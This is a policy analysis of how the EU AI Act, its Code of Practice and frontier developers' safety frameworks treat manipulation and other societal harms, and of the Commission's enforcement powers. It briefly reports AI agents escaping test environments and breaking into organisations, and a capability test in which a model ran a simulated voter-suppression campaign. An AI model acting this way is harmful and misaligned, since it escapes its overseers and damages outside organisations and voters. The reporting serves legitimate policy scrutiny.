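The threshold for automated research comes closest to covering a structural harm, because one of Anthropic's concerns is that such research could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. For models at this level, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer restrict what its own insiders, including its chief executive, can do with them. This would reduce the risk that those who control a very capable model suddenly misuse it to concentrate power, but it would not address governments slowly coming to depend on three suppliers.

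Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is also a general company policy, and its first version predates the Code. The April 2026 version has capability levels for CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research and misalignment. Misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, overlaps with the Code's loss of control. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, describes this version as an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

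| Document | Purpose | Which of the four named risks? | Any other harm to society? | Test or threshold for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Compliance with Californian law and the Code | All four | None named | No tier yet; monitoring after release |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Company policy | Not manipulation | None tracked | Handled elsewhere |
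| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Compliance with Californian law and other rules | All four | None in the company's description | Part of a tiered system |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, April 2026 | Company policy | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI | Balance of power, as a possible result of automated research | None |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, April 2026 | Company policy | All four, with misalignment in place of loss of control | No capability level | Exploratory capability level |

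Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have also published safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the policies of twelve developers, including these three but not Mistral. One common element is the capability threshold, a level at which a specific capability would pose a severe risk and require new mitigations. Policies built on such thresholds are poorly suited to harms that grow mainly because more people use a model.

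System cards cover more topics. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports a new set of tests on election integrity, in which the model produced fewer failed or borderline responses than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Another Anthropic system card has sections on political bias, social bias, suicide and self-harm, and eating disorders. All of these topics relate to harms in the Code's appendix. But the *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no thresholds for them, so a bad result wouldn't trigger new safeguards under that policy.

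Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic used these tests in its search for other systemic risks under the Code. They also can't tell whether a company considered discrimination and rejected it for good reasons, or hardly considered it at all. OpenAI describes a broad process for identifying risks, with input from academics, industry bodies and the European Commission, but its public summary doesn't list any risks it considered and rejected. The AI Office, which receives the Model Reports, is in a much better position to judge.

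### How OpenAI and Google treat manipulation

OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of its main risks. Under its original Preparedness Framework, the risk was "Critical" if a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The company removed the category in April 2025, three months before the final Code was published. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry.

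When OpenAI announced the change, it said it would track a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including through its Model Spec (the published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the new framework as a whole, and that some critics objected specifically to the removal of persuasion.

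The Code then required signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes this risk and mentions election interference and coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. But OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks named in the Code. The framework sets out three tiers for cyber offence, each with examples, whereas its section on manipulation has no tiers and describes the approach as "exploratory".

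This looks like a gap, because the Code requires measurable tiers for all four named risks. The full framework that OpenAI sends to the AI Office may contain a tier that the public summary omits. But the summary describes OpenAI's whole approach to manipulation as unfinished, so a detailed unpublished tier seems unlikely.

OpenAI argues that many of these risks are best handled by monitoring after release rather than by testing a model beforehand. This argument has some merit. A request for ten friendly comments about a candidate is harmless from a volunteer but not from one of 5,000 fake accounts under the same control. Testing the model alone can't distinguish these cases, but a company that monitors its accounts may be able to. However, monitoring works only where the provider can see how people use the model, and it finds a campaign only after it has started, so it can supplement but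 not replace the assessment that the Code requires before release.

Google added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. The new critical capability level covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Google DeepMind (2025) also refers to expected harm "at severe scale". These terms leave much to Google's judgement, but they at least commit it to checking whether a model has reached the level. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level exploratory in March 2026.

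Anthropic has tested whether a model can run a propaganda campaign by itself. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, by hugobowne, summarises the test, which first appeared in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model received tools for a simulated social network, where it had to cope with moderators and opponents. In one of two scenarios, it ran a fake grassroots campaign to reduce voter turnout. Anthropic used a version trained less to refuse harmful requests, to measure what the model could do rather than how well its safeguards worked.

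The test is designed to detect help with "persuasion, deception, or personalized targeting at scale", which closely resembles the Code's definition of harmful manipulation. It also shows that a developer can test at least part of this risk before release, which weakens the case for relying on monitoring alone. But a simulated network has no real voters, so the test can show that a model can run such a campaign, but not whether the campaign would keep anyone from voting.

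### From a conversation to an electorate

Researchers need human participants to find out whether AI changes people's minds. In a study Google DeepMind described in March 2026, researchers measured each participant's attitude to a subject, then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups: one without AI, one whose AI had explicit steering, and one whose AI had non-explicit steering. Afterwards they measured attitudes again, gave participants a chance to act on their views, asked them about the experience and debriefed them. Google wanted to measure both whether manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily a model attempts it (propensity).

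Random assignment is the main strength of this design. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the treatment probably caused the difference. Asking people to act is also useful, because many people will change their survey answers without changing their behavior.

But even a large effect in such a study wouldn't show that AI had changed an election. Participants have agreed to take part and normally finish the conversation, whereas voters can leave a conversation early or never start one. Researchers usually measure attitudes soon after the conversation, and the change may fade before polling day. Voters also hear from friends, journalists and rival campaigns, some of which may use AI to argue the opposite.

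To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a conversation raises support for a candidate by five percentage points among the people who have it. If 2% of voters have such a conversation and half of the effect fades before the election, the candidate's overall support rises by 0.05 points, or 50 votes in every 100,000. If half of all voters discuss politics with an assistant that has the same slant, the rise is 1.25 points with the same fading, which could decide a close election.

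The model is equally persuasive in both cases, and only its reach differs. An experiment with single conversations could also underestimate the effect, since people may come to trust an assistant they have used every day for a year. To estimate the effect on an electorate, researchers would need to know who uses AI for political questions, how often, and how long any change in opinion lasts. Providers have much of the information about use, but they can't get it from a laboratory test before release.

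The EU's transparency rules for chatbots may do little about persuasion. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher at the think tank Interface, told Soares that AI has significant persuasive power even when users know they are talking to a chatbot. A label saying that they are talking to a machine also doesn't show them whether a reply is accurate or slanted.

Under the Code, the assistant with a slant may well count as harmful manipulation if a company or a political group introduced the slant on purpose. It probably doesn't count if the slant came from the training data and nobody intended it, although the effect on the vote could be the same.

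### A template for the Code

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a complete framework might look like. It takes the perspective of an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the Code. METR doesn't recommend it as good practice and doesn't believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels, so it is best read as a guide to the legal requirements.

The draft is most specific about risks that developers already have tests for. For cyber offence, a model reaches the lowest tier if it can succeed half the time on problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The threshold for the next tier is 40 hours. Each tier has its own safeguards, such as identity checks for users who want advanced cyber capabilities.

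For manipulation, METR copied the Code's definition, added a note that developers should define a measurable tier, and left the tier blank. It also listed possible mitigations, including not training a model to influence opinions covertly, and working with social media companies to limit uses that would favour one political group. The August 2025 version suggests two persuasion studies as possible tests for manipulation, but ten tests and other measurements for loss of control. It gives sample scenarios for cyberattacks, weapons and several ways of losing control over AI, but none for manipulation.

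The draft contains even less on other systemic risks. The August version named freedom of expression, economic security and concentration of power as examples to consider, but the November version dropped them. In both versions, METR reminded developers to include every risk they identify. In November it also explained that developers may use criteria other than tiers for risks outside the four, but gave no worked example. A company that started from this template would have to set its own standard for an acceptable level of discrimination.

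The template is stricter than the Code in one respect. Its imaginary developer promises to publish in its model cards which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. The Code doesn't explicitly require this even in the confidential report. If real developers did the same, outsiders could see why a company had excluded a risk to democracy, and researchers could challenge its reasons.

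### Why developers concentrate on severe, measurable harm

OpenAI's five criteria contain most of the case for a narrow list. A company needs a clear test if it is going to delay a valuable product, and it can't clearly test for everything. There may be time to deal with a slow, repairable harm after a model is released, but there is no such time if the model helps someone spread a dangerous virus.

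Anthropic says it keeps its voluntary policy narrow for a different reason, to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most rather than cover every obligation it has. It deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on social effects. This division is sensible as long as somebody in the company can still delay a release because of what that research finds.

Anthropic also describes a collective action problem. The overall danger depends on what all developers do, so if one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful may set the pace of AI development. Anthropic makes this argument about catastrophic risks, but it applies at least as well to structural harms, since customers can switch to a competitor's model.

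This is a reason for common rules, and Anthropic thinks third parties should oversee all relevant frontier developers. But its June 2026 proposals for regulation listed only biological weapons, cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control and AI that automates its own research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. If governments adopted that list, the collective action problem would remain for manipulation and most harms to society.

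Critics answer that developers are still partly responsible for a risk that is hard to measure or that society must help to manage. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society as a whole, but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI. The blogger also asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, to evaluate the company's argument. The model's response described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and included a recommendation to at least keep persuasion as a subject of research. A chatbot's opinion isn't evidence, but the recommendation is reasonable, because OpenAI already had a research category for severe risks that didn't yet meet its criteria and could have put persuasion there.

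The critics have the better argument about which risks to assess. OpenAI's criteria may be a good way to decide when to stop a release, but requiring a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable excludes slow harms almost by definition. It also relies on people noticing slow harms in time to repair them, which is doubtful if nobody is measuring those harms.

The policies are still changing. In August 2026, after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The changes it described concerned security, monitoring and alignment rather than effects on society. In late October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which is one of the places where it deals with persuasion. Human agency is now one of the Model Spec's five core values,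 and models are meant to help users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't fully follow the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

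## What can the Commission do about a risk that the Code does not name?

The European Commission can act on a risk other than the four the Code names, because its powers come from the AI Act. The Act requires providers to assess any possible systemic risk, and Article 55 covers risks that stem from the use of a model as well as from its development. The duty can therefore extend to a harm that appears only after millions of people have adopted a model. The main difficulty is proof, because the Commission can ask questions on very little evidence but needs much more to order a change or impose a fine.

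### From a question to a fine

Suppose a provider finds that its new model is no more biased than the old one and drops discrimination from its list of systemic risks. The Commission suspects that this is a mistake, because thousands of European firms now use the model to sort job applications.

The Commission would normally begin by asking for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it may request the documents that providers have to keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. To make a request, it doesn't have to show that discrimination is a systemic risk. It could ask for the results of the bias tests, the provider's reasons for dropping the risk, and figures on how many firms use the model in recruitment. This may be the most useful power for diffuse harms, because much of the evidence is in records that only the provider has.

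The AI Office can next evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this if the information the Office has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or if the Office is investigating systemic risks from a model in the top tier. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then obtain access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

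An evaluation would suit the discrimination case well. The experts could give the new model and the old one the same applications under different names. They could also compare several providers' models to look for the kind of shared exclusion that Bone and colleagues could find only by studying ten models together. Access to a model would help much less with entry-level work or concentration of power, since even the source code doesn't show how employers and ministries use the model.

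The European Commission's *Article 93* then allows the Commission to request three kinds of measures:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set duties for general-purpose models whether or not they carry systemic risk;
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

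The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk, so the Commission apparently can't use that item to make the provider go back and assess discrimination. The Commission has to evaluate the model and find a serious concern before it can require mitigation. A recital in Springlex (2024), an online copy of the Act, likewise refers to mitigation "in the case of identified systemic risks". This makes it harder for the Commission to act on harms that nobody can test in a model, because an evaluation may never reveal a serious concern.

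The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model without an evaluation, as long as the measure is necessary and appropriate. But a court would probably find it disproportionate to withdraw a widely used model over a social effect that nobody had measured.

A negotiated result seems more likely. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider, and if the provider offers commitments, the Commission may make them binding and close the case. For a slow harm, a provider might promise to publish records of use by country and occupation. Neither side would then have to argue in court about what "specific" means.

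As a last step, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It must first find that the provider intentionally or negligently breached the Act, gave incomplete or misleading answers, refused access or ignored a corrective measure. Because a breach of the Act is a separate ground, the Commission could presumably fine a provider for failing to assess discrimination even if it couldn't order the assessment.

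### What the Commission would have to prove

The Commission could more easily argue that the provider failed to assess a *possible* systemic risk. It would need evidence that discrimination might meet the definition in Article 3(65). If that definition is read to require that advanced models make a risk markedly greater, the Commission could cite Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models share more of their errors. It shouldn't have to prove that the harm has occurred or that the risk is unacceptable.

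Negligence might be harder to show. The provider could argue that the meaning of "specific" is unsettled and that the chairs who led the drafting of the Code publicly supported a strict reading. This might persuade a court that the provider's mistake was reasonable, though it wouldn't make its assessment lawful.

If the provider signed the Code, the Commission's case depends largely on whether the provider considered the risk before leaving it out. For example, the list in Appendix 1.1 includes non-discrimination, and signatories have promised to draw on that list. A signatory that never considered discrimination has broken this commitment, which should be fairly easy to prove from its records. But if it considered the risk and rejected it for stated reasons, the Commission has to show that those reasons were wrong. The signatory can also argue that it followed a process the Commission had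 told providers they could rely on.

A provider that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, has made no such promise. The Commission would have to argue from the Act alone that a proper assessment should have included discrimination, perhaps citing the Code as evidence of good practice. But the provider would also have to explain its own method, and its case would be weak if it had no record of considering fundamental rights.

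Requiring a provider to reduce the risk is harder, because the Commission needs the evaluation and the serious concern described in Article 93. Concern is a lower standard than proof of damage, but it must be about a systemic risk, so the provider can raise every objection to the definition again. For lost entry-level jobs, the Commission would also have to connect the losses to one company's model, which it can't do with existing studies.

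### Who can start a case

The Commission can act on its own initiative, but several groups can give it a reason to.

**The scientific panel** has the most formal role. The Commission appointed its 60 independent experts, along with an advisory forum, in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the top tier (European Commission, *Article 90*). An alert can lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

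The requirement that a risk be "concrete" and "identifiable" makes it harder for the panel to issue an alert about diffuse harms. An alert has to concern a particular model and describe the relevant facts, so a general decline in trust probably wouldn't qualify. Bias in one model probably would if the panel had good test results.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it, and may close it without taking any measures. The panel's rapporteur on a task can also ask for an information request to be sent to a provider, if a third of the members support it.

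The panel's membership may affect which harms it notices. The regulation requires suitable expertise, including in fundamental rights and equality "as appropriate". The European Commission lists the members' fields as including capability evaluation, cyber offence and "emergent systemic risks", but doesn't mention labour markets or elections. The panel can make up for this by holding hearings with outside stakeholders, which any three members can request. The conclusions of a hearing must be public, so it could at least create a public record of a neglected harm.

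**Downstream providers**, the firms that build products on a model, have a right to complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2). According to Mondaq, a complaint may concern the duty to mitigate systemic risk, and a well-supported one can give the Office a factual basis for an inquiry. A recruitment software firm might notice bias that the model's provider missed. But it might hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on, especially if its customers could then ask why it had used a biased model.

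**Whistleblowers** may matter more for the unnamed risks than for the named ones, because outsiders usually can't see which risks a company considered and rejected. The Commission offers a secure reporting tool for people who work with model providers. An employee could report, for example, that managers had ignored internal research on emotional dependence.

**Members of the public** have a separate complaint tool, but it covers providers of AI *systems* that the AI Office supervises. A ChatGPT user could use it to complain that the chatbot breaches the rules for systems, but apparently not that OpenAI's assessment of the underlying model left out a harm to society. The Office can still read and act on such a complaint, and a Commission official told Soares that it would monitor concerns raised by EU citizens.

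### People harmed only as a group

A 23-year-old who can't find a first job because employers in her field have stopped hiring beginners would find it hard to use any of the formal channels. No one has discriminated against her, and she may never have used the model. A fine on the provider wouldn't compensate her.

People harmed by a banned product are in a better position because they have an identifiable injury and a clear rule to rely on. Since 2 December 2026, a woman whose picture someone has put through an undressing app has been able to complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

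The AI Act also amends the EU's directive on representative actions, which lets approved bodies such as consumer organisations sue on behalf of consumers. The directive might help users whose mental health a chatbot had harmed, but it is poorly suited to job seekers and voters, because they don't suffer the harm as consumers. Even a consumer organisation would have to prove the breach and persuade a court that the duty to assess systemic risk protects its members' interests.

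Smuha's proposal to borrow from environmental law, with public monitoring and access to the courts for harms to shared interests, would go much further than the current rules for models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that some members of the European Parliament have proposed adding liability provisions to the Act. Liability would help people who can prove a loss, but the young job seeker would still have to show which model, if any, had kept her out of a job.

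For now, a group harmed only collectively can supply evidence and lobby the panel or the advisory forum, but it has no reliable remedy of its own and depends on the Commission to act.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's opening statement listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the Code's four risks, which gave some encouragement to those who want broader enforcement. A press statement isn't binding, but a provider that claims its duties end with those four risks would have to explain why the Commission disagrees. The statement didn't mention employment, concentration of power or society as a whole.

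The journalist Borak reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026) that the AI Office was expected to begin with issues such as safety and security, which it did. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August.

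One set of requests covered safety and security, independent external evaluation, and the monitoring of models after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, covered those summaries and copyright. Providers of top-tier models also received questions about their duties under Article 55. Some of those questions could have touched on harms to society, but the published subjects don't include any. The questions on monitoring are the most promising, because a company that monitors only for cyberattacks is unlikely to notice growing dependence.

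The next steps followed several incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and then sent requests to both companies. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, model monitoring and self-improving AI.

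In November, Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, said the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had sometimes learned of cases from the press. If the regulator lacks an overview of break-ins, it is even less likely to notice a slow harm that never produces an incident.

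Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests so far and was assessing the replies. One legal dispute is whether the Act's research exemption covers tests before release. That dispute would not affect most harms to society, since they arise when people use a released model.

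None of the publicly known steps under the systemic-risk duties has been about a harm to society. The incidents concern loss of control and cyber offence, two of the four risks that the Code names. Starting there was reasonable, because the agents had attacked real organisations. Nobody has yet tested the Commission's powers on any of the other risks, though this doesn't prove that the Commission will ignore them.

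Limited staffing may keep it that way for a while. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, argued that such a small staff should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. She also cautioned against neglecting biological and loss-of-control risks just because there had been no visible warning. The same could be said of slow harms, though adding them would stretch the staff further.

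The Commission can also pursue such risks under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It used the DSA to investigate Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), and by October 2026 it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI therefore has to assess ChatGPT's effects on elections, minors and mental well-being, whether or not those effects are specific to advanced models. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, wants the DSA team and the AI Office to connect their risk assessments. A DSA report that traced a harm to the underlying model could then give the AI Office grounds to ask about the model.

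### Changing the category without a new law

The Commission also has several ways to influence what providers assess without asking legislators to amend the Act.

| Instrument | What it could change | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | How the Commission reads "specific" and "society as a whole" | The 2025 guidelines mainly settle which models and providers the rules cover |
| Revised Code | The named risks and the process for the others | Providers still work with the text of July 2025 |
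| Harmonised standards | What gives a provider a presumption of conformity | None appears to cover these duties yet |
| Delegated acts | Which models are in the top tier | The computation threshold is still 10²⁵ operations |
| Implementing acts | How the panel and model evaluations work | The panel's rules date from March 2025; Article 92 also requires rules on evaluations |

Guidelines would be the quickest option. The Commission could state how much greater a risk must be in advanced models, and whether providers should compare them with the previous generation or with models from several years earlier. But guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Commission could also use them to narrow the category, as the Code's chairs asked it to do. Its mention of fundamental rights in August suggests that it hasn't adopted their position. The Commission has also been busy with other guidance. The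 2025 proposal for the AI Omnibus, published by the Council of the EU, lists guidelines in preparation on subjects including high-risk systems and transparency.

A revised Code could add large-scale discrimination as a fifth named risk. Every signatory would then have to analyse it, and reasonable tests already exist. But the Code is voluntary, and a longer list might lead signatories to leave. Meta has refused to sign, and xAI accepted only one chapter. The drafters would also have to show that the new risk meets the specificity condition, or face the argument that the Code goes beyond the Act. A more modest revision could require signatories to publish which risks they rejected and why, as METR's template does.

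A harmonised standard would carry more legal weight than the Code, because complying with it would give a provider a presumption of conformity. That could help if the standard included a serious method for assessing effects on society. But if the standard covered the search for systemic risks and had detailed methods only for cyberattacks and weapons, it could do damage, since a provider might gain the presumption after barely searching for anything else.

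Delegated acts are less suitable. The Commission could use them to lower the computation threshold or to set a figure for end-users in Annex XIII, which might bring a popular chatbot with modest abilities into the top tier. But delegated acts can't change the definition of systemic risk, so that chatbot's provider could still deny that its social effects count. Either change would also give a small staff more providers to supervise.

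Implementing acts can't redefine the harms either, but they can affect whether anyone looks for them. The rules on evaluations could provide for social scientists as well as engineers, and the Commission could amend the panel's rules to require expertise in labour markets or elections. These changes would improve only the evidence, and a provider could still dispute what it means in law.

Guidelines on the word "specific" therefore seem the best place to start, because most cases about an unnamed risk would depend on what that word means. The drafters of a revised Code or a standard would also need to know this before they could defend a longer list of risks.
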